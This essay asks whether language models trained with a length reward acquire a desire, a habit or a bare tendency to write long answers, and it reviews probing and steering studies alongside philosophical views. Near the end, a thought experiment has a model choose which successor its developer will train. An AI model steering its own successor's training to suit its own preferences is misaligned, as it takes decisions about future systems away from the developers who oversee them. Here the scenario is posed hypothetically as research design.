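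Zhou and Ackerman tested something similar by promising models a preferred outcome for winning a writing competition, but the promise had no detectable effect. One objection is that the models may have known that the sponsor was fictional. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* replies that the models' reasoning rarely showed such suspicion, and that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did make a difference. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, such as bioweapons research, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries whose prompt named no outcome. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so a mention of bioweapons could trigger a weaker effort even in a model that didn't believe in the sponsor.

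*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It found that models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, and that the ratings correlated strongly with effort and performance. In a reply to a reader, *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out that these comparisons are between different tasks, so a high rating may just be a prediction that the model will do well. That criticism seems fair, since a model might rate long essays highly because it writes them well, whether or not it cares about their length. Zhou and Ackerman avoided the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

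*Do LLMs Have Desires?* recommends assuming that language models lack desires until there is evidence that they have them. Even if that is the right default, it doesn't support the conclusion that the preference for length is a habit. That claim also needs evidence, including evidence that a reward created the habit. Without such evidence, the third premise fits a bare tendency just as well.

The usual objection to the third premise is that many models shorten their answers when asked. A defender of the premise can reply that the request may itself be a trained cue for brevity. But if anything that changes an answer's length counts as a cue, no result could be evidence against the claim that the preference is a habit.

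A better test would give the model a reason to be brief without asking it to be. For example, a user might mention that an engraver will cut the reply into a brass plate at £4 a letter. A six-word reply would suggest that the model had worked out what a long answer would cost, rather than followed a bare tendency. But a bare tendency could also produce that reply, since inscriptions are usually short. The researcher would therefore need several such reasons, including some that people don't usually associate with short text.

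### The argument for neither

1. The length of an answer results from many separate choices of tokens.
2. So no single state of the model produces long answers.
3. A desire or habit of writing at length would have to be a single state that produces long answers.
4. So the model has neither.

A very simple model can learn to give longer answers without keeping track of length. If its end token has a probability of 1% at every step, its answers average 100 tokens. If training lowers that probability to a third of 1%, they average 300 tokens, although each step has hardly changed.

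But the second premise doesn't follow from the first. Someone who walks to the station takes a thousand separate steps, but may take them all with a single intention. Whether a language model has anything comparable depends on how it works internally.

The third premise is also doubtful. A model might have separate habits of giving an example for every point, ending with a summary and offering further help. These habits would make its answers long, although none of them is a habit of writing at length. The argument would then be right that no single state explains the length, but its conclusion that habit has nothing to do with it would be wrong.

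### Is length represented before an answer begins?

Several groups have looked for such a state with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict something from a language model's internal activations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted the length of an answer from the activations on the prompt alone. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths for four chat models and more weakly for the base models they were fine-tuned from, though this doesn't show that a length reward caused the difference. Sheng and colleagues predicted the length of a model's reasoning before it began, with correlations above 0.8.

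In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) compared the simplest kind of probe, a weighted sum of the activations, with cruder predictions. The table shows how far off each prediction was for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to school mathematics questions.

| Prediction made before the answer begins | Average error |
|---|---|
| The same guess for every question | 59 tokens |
| Based on the length and wording of the question | 51 tokens |
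| Probe on the model's activations | 42 tokens |

The wording of the question thus accounts for about half of the probe's advantage over a fixed guess. The probe can't be much more accurate, because the model's answers to the same question varied by 30 to 35 tokens.

Early layers of the network may encode how long the answer is so far, and later layers how long it is likely to become. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found that activations in the second layer tracked how much text the model had already written. In *LARFT* (2026), probes could predict the final length at the first generated token, but only from about the tenth layer on.

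*LARFT* describes this as planning, but a probe can succeed without any plan. Hard questions get longer answers, so a probe could predict length from activations that represent difficulty. A probe would succeed even on the simple model with the end token if the end probability were 1% for trivia and a third of 1% for essays, because it would only have to tell the two kinds of question apart. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for this reason, and say they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate.

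Changing the activations is a stronger test. Merzouk and colleagues took the direction their probe had found and added it to Llama's activations at one layer, or subtracted it. Average length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without the change. But they didn't test random directions for comparison, and at an earlier layer adding the direction made answers shorter. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* reports that scaling particular units changed output length without making the output less informative.

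Sheng and colleagues found their direction by subtracting the average activations on easy questions from those on harder ones, so it may well represent difficulty. Subtracting the direction shortened the reasoning but didn't affect the length of the final answer. The subtraction seems to work by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. This effect is narrower than a general desire to write more.

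These results weaken the second premise of the argument for neither, since they make it plausible that a single internal state affects the length of a whole answer. They don't show that the state is a desire. It could be an estimate that only registers length, as a thermometer registers temperature, or it could also help bring the answer to a set length, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

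A researcher could test whether a model's estimate of its answer's length is a target or only a forecast by changing an answer partway through. Suppose the model usually writes 80 words on each of four points. The researcher replaces its first point with a complete version in 20 words and lets the model continue. If the estimate is only a forecast, it should drop by 60 words and the other points should stay about the same length. If the model is steering towards a total, the later points should grow to make up the difference. The test could miss a weak correction, because brief text tends to be followed by more brief text. Even a clear correction would show only that the model regulates length, which it might do as a means or out of habit.

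In existing work, the "Wait" result comes closest to this. When a small Qwen model wrote "Wait" in the middle of a solution, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, compared with a fall of about 1 token at comparable points. Merzouk and colleagues note that the probe may have just learned to respond to the word. Either way, the estimate changed in response to the text, as a forecast would.

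Asking a model why its answers are long is unlikely to show whether length is an end for it, since most models tested could barely predict even how long their answers would be. Dong and colleagues had models estimate the length of their answers before writing them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better.

### If the reward existed only in training

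Schroeder's theory ties desire to whatever drives reward-based learning, which in preference training is usually the reward model. If anything wanted long responses on this theory, it would be the reward model and the policy together, and developers separate the two when they release only the policy.

One might object that people keep their desires while they sleep, although they aren't learning from them. Similarly, a policy with fixed weights would learn again if training resumed. But a sleeper wakes with the same desires, while the policy would learn from whatever reward the developers chose next, and nothing in the policy determines that choice. If they rewarded brevity, for example, brevity would drive the learning.

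The answer could change if a model's own judgements supplied the reward. If developers trained a model on its ratings of its own answers, and those ratings depended on length, the model's representation of length would drive its learning. On Schroeder's theory, that looks like a desire, at least during training.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) appeals to learning within a conversation to answer the objection that a model with fixed weights can't have beliefs because it can't revise them. One could try the same reply for desires. But for that to work, the model would have to treat the length of its earlier replies as a success and adjust its later ones accordingly, not just continue in the same style. Any such desire would also end with the conversation.

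### What an interpretationist would say

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them explains its behaviour well. In the version given in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. On this view it doesn't matter much whether a single internal state produces long answers, so the argument for "neither" fails at its third premise.

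A model that gives long answers doesn't necessarily want to give them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that on the closely related dispositionalist view, one has to check whether an agent's dispositions as a whole are those of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. The desire also has to explain something. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss cases where a model uses a new name to refer to a new thing, which would be easier to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions.

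A desire for length explains comparatively little of what models do, and it fits the LIFEBench results badly. We can predict their behaviour better by assuming that a model writes about 300 words unless the user asks for something else, or that it wants to please the user and expects a full answer to do so. An interpretationist therefore has some reason to say that models want to please, but little reason to say that they want length.

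*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers instability perhaps the most serious threat to crediting language models with desires, since a slight change to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. It suggests two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie the changes in behavior. A model asked for an epic might then want length until the conversation ends, under the first reply, or produce it as a means to pleasing the user, under the second. Neither reply supports the claim that training left a lasting desire for length itself.

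A model that argues for a longer word limit may only be reproducing what writers say to editors. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that an animal doesn't acquire pain behaviour by imitating other creatures, whereas developers train language models to reproduce human patterns. But imitation of human text would affect the starting model too, so it can't easily explain a difference that appears only after training with a length reward. Comparing the starting and trained models is therefore more informative than interpreting the trained one alone.

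### Raising the limit and choosing a successor

Two thought experiments make the disagreement concrete. In the first, a model can write only 300 words, but it has a tool that adds another 300 and that it never used in training. Half of its questions need answers of 60 words, and half need answers of 900. Each time the model uses the tool, it loses one of the ten searches it can make to check its facts.

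On the long questions, any model that wants to answer properly has a reason to raise the limit, and training may also have taught it to avoid being cut off, since an unfinished answer usually gets no reward. The 60-word questions are therefore the better test. What the model gives up by raising the limit should matter to it if it aims at correct answers, as most models seem to. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that urging models to try harder didn't raise their scores on science, mathematics and programming tests, apparently because they were already doing their best.

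In the second experiment, a model chooses which of two successors its developer will train. The successors are equally accurate, but one averages 80 words an answer and the other 400. The model replies with a single letter, so making the choice gives it no chance to act on a habit of writing at length.

| Reading | Raising the limit for a 60-word question | Choosing a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic end | Raises it and fills the space, but less often as the cost rises | Picks the wordy one, if it cares about answers other than its own |
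| Instrumental end | Leaves it alone unless more words seem likely to help or please | Picks whichever seems likely to serve users better |
| Habit | Runs into the limit or stops before it, without using the tool | Has no preference |
| Bare tendency | Uses the tool only if similar text usually continues that way | Picks whichever answer is more probable after such a description |

As with the extra page, both experiments need a second model trained without the length reward for comparison.

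The successor experiment could miss a preference that is an end, because a model might want only its own answers to be long, in the way that a novelist who loves writing long books needn't care whether her students write them. The experiment could also give a false positive. If the researcher showed samples of each successor's writing, a model might pick the successor whose text resembled its own, just as models preferred questions that suited what they write anyway. Describing the successors only by their average length would avoid this, although "400 words" might itself suggest thoroughness.

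The choice would also be more convincing if the model had to give up accuracy to get the wordy successor. The researcher could make that successor 1% less accurate, then 5%, then 20%, and see when the model stopped choosing it. But a model may choose an outcome without being willing to work for it, so Zhou and Ackerman's competition would be a useful next test. In one prompt, the sponsor could promise to train the wordy successor if the model's entry won. In a matched prompt, the sponsor could promise to train the terse one instead. With about 8,400 pairs of entries, as in their study, the estimated win rate would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points, so a desire that raised it from 50% to 55% should be detectable.
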